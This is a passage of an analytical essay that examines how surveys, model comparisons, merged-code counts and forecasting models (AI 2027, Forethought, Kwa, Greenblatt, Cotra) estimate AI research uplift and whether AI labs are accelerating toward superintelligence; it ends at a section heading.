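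A variant of the simulation starts with today's partly automated labs, so it is more relevant to a single measurement. AI initially adds 10 per cent to the pace of progress, and its boost rises over five years to a maximum factor of between 2 and 32. Forethought also raises the median r to 1.7, because the easy findings remain at the earlier starting date, and assumes that the limits of software are further away. The chance of three years' progress in one year rises only from 56 to 59 per cent. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 per cent, presumably because of the more generous parameters.

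Forethought sets the climb in the boost as an input to this variant, tying it to growth in computing power over a five-year schedule. The simulation therefore does not calculate how much each software improvement adds to the boost. Forethought describes the climb as exponential in one place and linear in another. Halfway through a climb from 1.1 to 8, an exponential boost has reached about 3 and a linear one about 4.6. A lab that measured a multiplier of 3 at that point would be on schedule if the climb were exponential, but well behind if it were linear.

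### The path that AI 2027 assumes

The forecast behind AI 2027 bypasses ε. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign the multipliers 5, 25 and 250 to successively better AI researchers, and 2,000 to an artificial superintelligence that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They assume the multiplier rises exponentially between these milestones.

For each gap, they also estimate how long people would need to cross it without AI or more chips. Their median estimate is four years from the best coder to the best researcher, and they give a 15 per cent chance that the first such coder is already that good a researcher. Reaching an AI vastly better than any human researcher takes another 19 years, and superintelligence another 95. They then divide this human working time by the rising multiplier to get calendar time.

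At a constant multiplier of 25, the 19 years of human work would take about nine months. Because the multiplier is assumed to climb to 250 on the way, the gap takes less than four months. The assumed path matters more over the whole route. The three medians add up to 118 years of human work, which would take almost 24 years at a constant multiplier of 5, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the same route is about one year. Anyone who measured a multiplier of 5 and concluded that superintelligence was a year away would be basing nearly all of that conclusion on the assumed path.

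The human working times account for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a lab has done ten years' worth of research by the time it can automate its median researcher, and needs another five to match its best one. Those five years multiply total research by 1.5. They define the next gap as twice as large, so closing it takes two more 1.5-fold increases, from 15 years to about 34, which gives the 19 years. The implied r is about 4, far above Forethought's median, mainly because Kokotajlo and Lifland think measures of efficiency miss much of what a lab gains from new capabilities.

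There is less evidence for the multipliers. The step from 25 to 250 comes from a survey of eight current or former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as friends. The survey asked how much faster their company would move if everyone there were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was about 3.25 for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and two such jumps multiply to roughly 10. For the multiplier of 25, an itemised estimate gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland judged too high, so they used two survey-based methods instead. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

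They replaced the method in the same month. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, in significant part because the forecasters now expect smaller speedups before that point. So the early part of the multiplier's path, where a measurement taken today would fall, was one of the first things they revised.

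### The time series inside the assumptions

The evaluator can skip the second measurement only if somebody has already collected data over time to estimate ε and r, just as somebody had to for the doctor's half-life. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort, and measuring a growth rate requires data from at least two dates. The same is true of g, which is the change in the software level between two dates, even if they are close together.

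Their estimate of the feedback shows where ε comes from. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training computing power grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume better software has the same effect. With r at about 1, the feedback sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

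Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes ε about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on this evidence the feedback is at most a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

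But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. If each of the first eight points had added only 2 per cent, each of the last eight would have added about 15 per cent, and the lab would be at the threshold now. Ruling that out would take at least a third measurement, made between the other two.

Defenders of the single measurement can reply that the data may come from other periods or other fields. Eth and Davidson take this approach to r. They treat full automation as a special case in which AI supplies the research effort, so they use past human effort as a proxy for it. They also look to other industries for evidence that each doubling of cumulative effort brings a fixed number of doublings in performance. The costs of transistors and solar panels, for example, fell along a similar curve for decades as cumulative production grew.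 They admit that most of this support is speculative or indirect, and that a different relationship might overturn their analysis.

For r, the reply is reasonable but incomplete. Data from other fields are of limited use because the fields differ so much. With λ at 1, the values of β that Bloom and colleagues found would put the break-even ε at 0.2 if AI research resembles chip-making, and above 3 if it resembles the American economy as a whole. Data from AI's own past are more relevant, but they come from a period when researchers had more chips every year, and Eth and Davidson's condition applies to a fixed stock of chips. The simple ratio of growth rates is also exact only when the pace is steady, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and a self-accelerating lab's pace would not be steady.

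The reply is much weaker for ε. Chips and crops never did a growing share of the research that improved them, so they can't be used to estimate ε. Earlier AI models are the closest comparison, but if Cunningham and colleagues are right, ε was lower for those models.

One way to estimate ε from a single date is to assume that a lab spends its research budget efficiently. One per cent more of any input then raises research effort by one per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. A lab that spends a tenth of its budget on running AI systems for research would therefore get about 0.1 per cent more research effort from one per cent more of them. Cunningham and colleagues then convert capability gains into equivalent numbers of extra AI systems, using older data on the trade-off between training a model for longer and running it for longer. On their figures, ε is between one and two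 times AI's share of research spending. If r is 1, the feedback would sustain itself only if that share were at least half, and perhaps nearly all, of the budget.

An evaluator could get this share from a lab's accounts in one visit, although Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on it. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If spending moved at a similar rate, an ε calculated from January's accounts would have been too outdated to use by the summer.

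## The view that one study can contain its own comparison

An evaluator who spends one week at a lab can learn something about change without a second visit, by comparing that week's multiplier with the multiplier at another time. The multiplier before AI is 1 by definition. Staff can estimate last year's multiplier from memory and guess next year's, and the lab can usually still run last year's models for the evaluator to test.

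### The multiplier before AI

Suppose a lab has a multiplier of 2 in November 2026. Before useful AI existed, taking the AI away would have changed nothing, so the multiplier was 1. That starting value is true by definition, so it has no survey bias or noise. The multiplier has doubled since then, and the evaluator can calculate its average rate of increase.

That average depends heavily on when AI became useful. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the multiplier has risen by 19 per cent a year. But METR's trial found that AI was still slowing skilled programmers down in early 2025, and counting from March 2025, the rise is 52 per cent a year. If these rates continued for another three years, the multiplier would reach 3.4 at the first rate and 7.0 at the second, although both rates come from the same measurement.

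Even with an agreed starting date, the average rate of increase doesn't show the current rate. The multiplier could have reached 2 in November 2025 and stayed there for a year, in which case the current rate is zero. Or it could have been 1.2 until the summer and made most of its gains since, in which case the current rate is far above the average. The evaluator can conclude only that the multiplier was rising at least as fast as the average at some point.

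The average becomes a worse guide to the present each year. It would be a fair guide for a lab that adopted its first useful AI tool three months ago, but no leading lab started that recently.

The pace of progress has no such free baseline, so a pace ratio still requires a record of the earlier pace.

### Recollections and forecasts

One way to find out what happened between the baseline and the present is to ask people. In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR also asked how much AI multiplied the value of their work on three dates, using the same wording each time. The median answers were 1.3× for March 2025 (from memory), 2× for March 2026, and 2.5× for March 2027 (a forecast).

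According to these answers, AI's contribution is still growing, but more slowly. The median rises by 54 per cent, from 1.3 to 2, and then by 25 per cent, from 2 to 2.5. The absolute increase also shrinks, from 0.7 to 0.5, so the slowdown doesn't come from measuring change in percentages.

A slowdown of this size could matter a great deal. Suppose the staff of one lab gave these answers, and that the value figures are a good measure of researcher uplift. With λ = 0.5, rising uplift would push the pace of progress up at a rate of about 22 per cent a year before March 2026 and about 11 per cent a year afterwards. If harder findings pulled the pace down at 15 per cent a year, and staff and chips stayed constant, the lab would speed up in the first year and slow down in the second. Its multiplier would rise throughout. (METR's respondents work in many different places, and 129 of them are academics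 or PhD students, so their medians don't describe any actual lab.)

An earlier survey at Anthropic also relied on memory. Engineers and researchers there reported a productivity boost of 50 per cent, two to three times the boost of a year before. The productivity multiple rose by only 20 to 29 per cent, to 1.5 from what would have been between about 1.17 and 1.25.

The best argument for asking about several dates in one survey is that some errors cancel out. For example, developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor for every date, the true values would be 0.87, 1.33 and 1.67. The reported values would all be too high, but the rises between them would still be 54 and 25 per cent. So an evaluator who distrusts the staff's estimate of the level might still learn something from the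 trend.

But people may not make the same error when they remember, report and predict. Suppose they overestimate the past and present by a factor of 1.5 but the future by only 1.2. The true value for 2027 would then be 2.08, 56 per cent higher than in 2026, and the slowdown would disappear.

METR checked the recalled figure of 1.3×, which is broadly consistent with the speedup of about 32 per cent that developers in the trial perceived at the time. This suggests that respondents remember fairly well what people believed in March 2025. The agreement doesn't show that the belief was correct, since the same trial measured a slowdown.

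METR has other reasons to doubt the answers. Its own staff gave lower value estimates than any other subgroup, and METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about past gaps between perceived and actual gains. METR also looked closely at the seven people who answered 10× or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The remaining person seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive quantity of work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or output than in value.

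The sample may not be typical either, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part. METR then removed 10 of 359 responses for poor data quality, using a points system that counted a reported decline in AI's value over time as one possible sign of a bad response, even if the decline was real. Most of METR's main results change little with the cut-off, but very strict filters raise the median forecast for 2027 somewhat, which makes the slowdown smaller.

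Comparing medians is also a crude way to measure change, because the median respondent may be a different person for 2025 and 2026. METR could calculate each respondent's rise and take the median of those, which might not be 54 per cent.

METR wants to repeat the survey with the same people. In March 2027, it could compare what they report with the 2.5× they forecast. It could also test their memory by asking them to recall March 2026 and comparing their answers with those they gave at the time. For now, the three medians are opinions that people formed in one sitting, and anyone who thinks of AI progress as a smooth curve can easily give three numbers that fit one.

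### Old and new models in the same week

Nobody can go back and measure last year's productivity, but a lab can put last year's model in front of today's staff. It could randomly assign comparable tasks to the old model or the new one and run the whole test in a week. The people, the chips and the difficulty of new findings would be the same for both models, so any systematic difference in uplift would come from the models. This gives a direct estimate of the uplift elasticity:

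ε = ln(u with the new model ÷ u with the old model) ÷ ln(S of the new model ÷ S of the old model)

If the new model's software is 2.7 times as good and staff are 1.5 times as productive with it, ε is about 0.41. The evaluator could put this value straight into the formula for the change in pace, but would also need the returns to research, r, which a test of models can't provide.

Nobody in such a test has to work without AI, a requirement that skewed the second trial by METR (2026). Participants can instead work with an older model for a few days, which is a smaller sacrifice.

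Adding a third model would show whether ε is changing. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that most of the gain in uplift since early 2025 came late in that period. A lab could check this today by testing a model from the middle of the period.

METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 came close to this design. Participants were 1.8 times as fast with the newer model, Fable 5, on one research task, but estimating ε also requires knowing how far apart the models are. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to software that is 2.7 times as good. ε would be 0.59 if Fable 5 were 6.5 points ahead, but about 1.3 if it were only 3 points ahead. Part of the lead might also come from a larger training run, in which case crediting the whole gain in uplift to better software would overstate ε.

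### Two surveys at Anthropic

One might try to get the same comparison from surveys that a company has already run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, includes a survey of 16 technical staff. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a mean of 152 per cent and a median of 100 per cent. As multiples, the answers ranged from 1.3 to 8, with a mean of 2.52 and a median of 2.

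Two months later, Anthropic published another staff survey, this one about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a geometric mean of about 4× relative to having no AI. METR describes this survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Dividing 4 by 2.52 suggests that staff were 1.59 times as productive with Mythos as with Opus 4.6, but a like-for-like comparison would give a higher ratio. The 2.52 is an ordinary mean, while the 4 is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers and is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers. The median in Anthropic's March poll was also about four, twice the Opus median. Using this ratio of 2 instead of 1.59 makes ε 1.5 times as high, whatever the difference in software level between the models.

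The Opus average also depends heavily on individual answers. At least one of the 16 people answered 8×, and removing one such answer lowers the mean from 2.52 to about 2.15 and raises the ratio to 1.86.

Anthropic chose the 16 to include people in general research and infrastructure, because its previous surveys had focused on heavy users of AI. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer the Slack poll, some of the apparent gain reflects who took part. Mythos was also new, which may have affected the answers. Anthropic's staff first had wide access to it on 24 February, and in the first weeks some claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind.

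Another pair of questions shows how comparing separate surveys can mislead. Anthropic asked the 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or after three months of work on the tools around it. Five initially said yes. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, so it reported a final count of zero. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied primarily on this survey to judge the model's capabilities. When Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos, five gave similar answers, but Anthropic did not follow up. The reported counts, zero of 16 and five of 18, suggest a big jump between the models, while the initial answers, five of 16 and five of 18, suggest no change.

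A better survey would ask the same people about both models in the same week, with the same definition of productivity. Anthropic did a little of this in the Opus 4.6 survey when it asked the 16 people to compare the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Nobody thought the later improvement was larger. An evaluator needs this kind of comparison between two changes to tell whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down. But the answers included no numbers, and Opus models belong to a larger and more expensive line than Sonnet models, so the earlier improvement did not come from better software alone. The result was also a poor guide to later progress, because Mythos improved on its predecessors by more than Anthropic's earlier trend.

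### Tests without people

Models can also take the same tests on their own. The Mythos system card gives scores for three successive models on several research tasks. The scores in the first three rows below measure how much the model improved a piece of code or a simulated robot's performance.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
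| Speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on a chip | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler for an unusual programming language (tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Whether improvement is speeding up depends on the task. In language-model training, the score roughly doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and then rose by about 50 per cent. The robot score rose by 8 per cent and then by 47 per cent. On the other two tasks, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

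A score can depend as much on the scaffold, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, as on the model itself. Opus 4.6 reached a 427× speedup on the kernel task with an experimental scaffold, which beats Mythos with the standard one. The scores are also hard to convert into labour. Anthropic equates a 200× kernel speedup with about 8 hours of expert work and a 300× speedup with about 40 hours, so a 50% higher score represents five times the work.

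Outside testers used a task closer to real research, an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos rediscovered four of the problem's five key insights, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers thought the problem might be especially well suited to AI because it was clearly defined and gave fast feedback. None of these tests measures uplift, which also depends on how people choose work for the model and how long they spend checking its output.

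Tests with people have a different limitation. Staff know more about working with AI than they did a year ago, so they may get more out of the old model now than when it was new. They may also get less out of it if they have built tools and habits around the new model. The test isolates the difference between the models, but a lab's actual multiplier also changes as its staff learn.

### What a single date can reveal

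Epidemiologists have estimated an epidemic's growth rate from a single day's data. Hay, Kennedy-Shaffer and colleagues (2021) did this in *Estimating Epidemiologic Dynamics from Cross-Sectional Viral Load Distributions*, using the amount of virus in people's test samples. Viral load peaks soon after infection and then declines, so it tends to be higher in a growing epidemic, where more of the infected people caught the virus recently. With a model of how viral load changes after infection, researchers can estimate the growth rate from the distribution on one day. AI uplift also varies widely between people, and METR found that those with more experience of AI tools report larger gains. But nobody has an equivalent model of how the spread of uplift across a lab's staff changes as the average rises. Epidemiologists could build theirs because other researchers had tested the same patients repeatedly.

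The table below gives the fewest measurements that could answer each question if every measurement were exact. Real measurements have errors, which grow quickly when an evaluator looks for a change in the rate of change. Suppose three independent measurements of a multiplier each have a standard error of 10 per cent. The standard error is then about 14 per cent for the proportional rise between two of them, and about 24 per cent for the difference between two successive rises. A slowdown as large as the one in METR's survey, from 54 to 25 per cent, would be smaller than its standard error.

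The last row covers only the strength of the feedback, ε. Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself also depends on r.

| Question | Fewest measurements | Assumption that could replace one |
|---|---|---|
| How high is the multiplier today? | One, comparing work with and without AI on the same date | The multiplier has followed a known path since an earlier measurement |
| How fast has it risen on average since before AI? | Two | It was 1 before useful AI existed |
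| How fast is it changing now? | Two, both recent | It has risen at a steady rate since the baseline |
| Is that rate itself changing? | Three | The growth equation holds, with known and constant parameters |
| How strongly does better software raise uplift (ε)? | Two measurements of uplift, with models whose software levels are known; both can be made in the same week | The lab spends its research budget efficiently, so that AI's share of spending reveals what a little more AI would add |

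## How a researcher's speedup converts into faster progress

Even an evaluator with several good measurements of researcher uplift has to convert them into a pace of progress before saying whether a lab is speeding up. The conversion is m = u^λ, where u is the uplift, m is the pace of progress, and λ is the labour exponent. Three forecasters tried this for Anthropic in 2026, all without a measurement of λ. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research started from a staff survey in April, and Kwa started from a count of merged code in July. In November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) started from the pace of progress and worked back to researcher uplift.

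### From merged code to research speed

Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The share was a few per cent before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic gives the baseline for the eightfold rise in merged code as 2021 to 2025, while Kwa gives it as 2021 to 2024. The eightfold figure is an average over everyone who contributes code, so a few people running many agents could account for a large part of the rise.

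Kwa asked how much more research someone does if they produce eight times as much code. Coding is only part of the job, so the increase must be less than eightfold. He used the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for work that needs more than one input. If researchers spent a share c of their time coding before AI, and their other work stays the same, then multiplying their code by M multiplies their research by M^c. If they spent half their time coding, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

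The share of one half is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable, and he is quite uncertain about it. A share of 40 per cent would give an uplift of 2.3, and 60 per cent would give 3.5. He also assumed that AI does not help outside coding. If it made the other work even 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2.

To convert a researcher's speedup into faster research, Kwa used two exponents from Greenblatt, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. Because they add up to 1, a lab with twice the labour and twice the computing power does research twice as fast. If computing power stays fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks basically requires AI to do more than 90 per cent of the coding.

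### Why it hardly matters whether code can replace other work

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1. This elasticity measures how well code can stand in for thinking, writing and running experiments. At σ = 0, more code is useless without more of the other work. At a high σ, code can easily replace the other work. Nobody knows the true value of σ for AI research.

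Kwa found that how well code substitutes for other work barely changes the estimated uplift, because he started from the amount of code people produced, which already reflects how they chose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, people who become faster at coding move their hours to the tasks that now limit their progress. Their code output can then rise eightfold only if AI has made each hour of coding far more productive, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, people spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller gain per hour produces the same eightfold rise. In both cases the uplift is close to 2.8.

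| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The top row is implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 per cent of their time coding. At σ = 0, an eightfold rise would be impossible, because people who used to spend half their time coding could at most double both their code and their other work, however fast the coding became.

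The cancellation is so neat partly because of a coincidence. For values of σ near 1, the proportional change in uplift is approximately

c(1 − c) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when M is e², about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8. The method will become less reliable if the company's code output keeps growing. At thirty times the old output, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.5 if σ is 0.5 and 8.5 if σ is 2.

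### Wordy code and code of little value

All of this assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written before AI, and Kwa's main doubts are about this assumption. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote about 1.8 times as many lines with it (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing by 1.8 to correct for this reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times.

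AI may also speed up work on less important code more. Kwa tried assuming an eightfold speedup on low-stakes code but only a twofold speedup on high-stakes code. Under his other assumptions, this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.8 and 2.1 after also correcting for wordiness.

Some of the code people write with AI would never have existed without it. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Such work is worth something, or people wouldn't spend even a few minutes on it. Most people get a speedup of less than 25 on these jobs, so Kwa reasons that code that would have taken an hour to write without AI has at least 4 per cent of the value of an hour's worth of ordinary code, though this is a low floor. People may also write more code than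 their research needs because they enjoy working with AI.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how long code would have taken to write without AI. The research group Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to make each change that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of contributor-days included more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something else.

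After these deductions, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents was about 2.5. With an exponent of 0.55, research would be about 1.65 times as fast.

Kwa's post also shows how code per contributor grew over time. It was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He argues that wordiness can't explain most of this growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in the last quarter of 2025 and, by most accounts, the newer models are not much wordier.

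Kwa's conversion turns the three quarterly uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 into research speeds of 1.29, 1.62 and 1.77. The speed rose by 26 per cent and then by 9 per cent, so AI's contribution was still growing but more slowly. If AI code was equally wordy in each quarter, correcting for it would lower all three speeds by the same proportion and leave the percentage rises unchanged. Kwa extended the series as an exponential and got more than ten times the old output by the end of June. Three quarters are too few to tell a slowdown from exponential growth, especially as staff first got the much stronger Mythos Preview in the second.

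Kwa was not reassured by a multiplier below 2, because growth in computing power also raises research input. At an exponent of 0.45, the threefold yearly growth in computing power by itself raises research input about 1.6-fold a year. If the company had eight times as many chips in two years and an uplift of 3.5, its research input would be 5.1 times as great, even though the speedup multiplier would be only 2. How much faster progress would be would also depend on how much harder new findings had become.

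### What a true fourfold gain would mean

Greenblatt asked what would follow if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview were literally an uplift of 4. It would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. His median for AI that can fully automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research would move from five years to 2.5. Almost all of this change would come from concluding that the models were already much closer to those milestones than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress from the same starting point. A single measurement can therefore shift a forecast without showing how fast the uplift is changing, provided that the forecaster already has a view of how AI progress will unfold.

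Greenblatt did not believe the figure of 4. He guessed that the uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, though he said his confidence and precision were low. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also say something closer to 1.5. The public didn't know what the survey had asked or how long people had spent on it. If staff had interpreted the question as how much longer their current work would take without AI, the true uplift could be much lower. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of "productivity" than from a representative sample. His formula gives an 18 per cent increase in the speed of AI progress at an uplift of 1.55, compared with 75 per cent at an uplift of 4.

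Greenblatt also disagreed with Anthropic about how much uplift would double the overall pace. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt's constants give 5.3, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Most of this disagreement could be about λ. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, requiring an uplift of 8 implies a λ of 0.44, and requiring 40 implies a λ of 0.25. He allowed that Anthropic may instead have meant a score of 40 on a survey that mostly captures impressions.

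### From a doubled pace back to the researchers

Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the evidence the company redacted. She started from the published finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and asked how much AI must be helping the researchers for that to happen.

Faster researchers speed up only software, so software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of AI progress. It has to improve 2.5 times as fast if software accounts for two thirds of progress, and three times as fast if it accounts for half. Cotra also arrived at about 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumed that labour and computing power matter about equally in software research, so λ is 0.5 and the uplift is the square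 of the software speedup, or between 4 and 9.

She then raised the estimate to perhaps 10, because a lab that moves faster also uses up its easy findings faster. For example, suppose that a lab's software used to triple every year, with new staff and chips just making up for harder findings, and that λ and β are both 0.5. If AI raises the uplift to 6.25, the software starts to improve 2.5 times as fast. After three and a half months, it is about 1.6 times as good as it would have been at the old pace. The next findings are harder as a result, so keeping up the new pace takes an uplift of 10. After a full year, it takes about 32.

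Anthropic's staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which Cotra considered a surprisingly good match. The match is weaker if the staff overstated their gains. Greenblatt's guess in April was about 40 per cent of the survey figure, and applying the same ratio to 12 gives a little under 5.

Working backwards also magnifies errors. Calculating research speed from uplift means taking a square root, which shrinks a 10 per cent error to about 5 per cent. Cotra works in the other direction, which requires squaring, so a 10 per cent error in the software speedup becomes an error of about 21 per cent in the uplift. METR would not have been surprised if the pace had increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused all of the increase, and software accounts for two thirds of progress, those limits correspond to uplifts of about 2 and 16.

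The uplift also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed about 80 per cent, and after allowing for this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributed a 1.7-fold increase to AI. That lowers the uplift from 6.25 to 4.2, before any allowance for findings becoming harder to make.

### How far the exponent moves the answer

Greenblatt considered 0.55 the best value for λ but found 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the results of the three calculations for these values and for Cotra's 0.5.

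| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.55 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed if code output is 8× (uplift of 2.8) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Overall AI progress if the uplift is 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Uplift needed for software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast | 10–39 | 4–9 | 3.5–7.4 | 2.7–4.8 |

The results in each of the top two rows vary by a factor of about 1.5. That difference can determine whether a lab is above or below a doubling, where Anthropic has set a threshold in its safety policy. The exponent matters much more in the bottom row, where the researchers would be working at least ten times as fast if it is 0.3 and perhaps only three times as fast if it is 0.7.

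Kwa started from a measured code count and Cotra from a measured pace of improvement, while Greenblatt's 4 was an average of opinions. The other inputs are all assumptions: the share of time spent coding, the share of progress that comes from software, and λ. Kwa took his λ from Greenblatt, so their agreement on a speed of around 1.8 is not independent support for that figure.

The three estimates of uplift are also misleading if read as a time series. Greenblatt's guess was 1.55 in April, Kwa's was 2.5 in July and Cotra's was about 10 in November, a more than sixfold rise in seven months. Part of that rise may be real, since Anthropic's models improved. But Kwa's data cover April to June, so his estimate and Greenblatt's describe nearly the same period but differ by a factor of 1.6.

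### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Linch (2026) describes the compounding most explicitly in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writing that a twofold speedup this year may soon become fourfold, then eightfold, and so on.

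Future progress depends heavily on how soon the pace doubles again. Suppose a lab now moves at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles each time the lab completes what would have been a year's progress at the old pace. The next doubling comes after six months, the one after that takes three months, then six weeks, and the pace heads to infinity within a year. If the pace instead doubles once per calendar year, the lab makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third. That is very fast, but the pace never becomes infinite. If the pace never doubles again, the lab makes two years' worth of progress every year.

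Runaway acceleration requires AI to have caused the first doubling. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speedup in AI progress came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and reward. Such gains can run out regardless of how much AI speeds up researchers.

Uplift must also keep rising steeply. With λ at 0.5 and software accounting for two thirds of progress, reaching twice the old pace requires an uplift of 6.25, four times requires about 30, and eight times requires about 130. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of new findings. In the example of the lab whose software used to triple every year, uplift had to grow fivefold in a year just to hold the pace steady, so even very fast growth in uplift need not mean acceleration. Each one per cent gain in software in that example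 has to raise uplift by 0.6 per cent, or the pace falls. Davidson sees encouraging evidence for this feedback, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in the research labour that AI supplies.

The extrapolation also assumes that λ stays the same as uplift grows. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and the next doubling would take the lab roughly to that limit. Beyond it, a shortage of chips for experiments might slow research much more. Davidson argues that a twofold speedup from extra labour already rules out the strongest claims about this bottleneck, because they imply that such a speedup is impossible. He still considers it plausible that a chip shortage will start to slow research later.

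Finally, new findings must not become harder to make so quickly that the difficulty cancels the gains. Lifland and colleagues cite, among their forecasts, a toy model by Davidson that reaches superintelligence in around a year. They add the condition that a software-only singularity (another name for a software intelligence explosion) occurs. Under that condition, the feedback is already strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty, so the model's timeline is not evidence that an explosion will happen.

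Not all short forecasts depend on compounding. Linch thinks superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling was a one-time jump, because progress would still continue at twice the old pace. Lifland and colleagues forecast when there will be what they call a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Assuming the recent pace continues with no further acceleration, they get July or September 2027.

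Lifland and colleagues' other forecasts show how much the arrival date depends on past speedups. One extrapolates how much uplift each additional point of capability brings. It gives December 2027 if the staff's own reports of their uplift over time are accurate, but July 2027 if almost all of the speedup came in the past year. In another, they ran their full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median arrival date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because most of the runs that fit the November figure had a faster rise than 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

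## Whether returns to research are high enough

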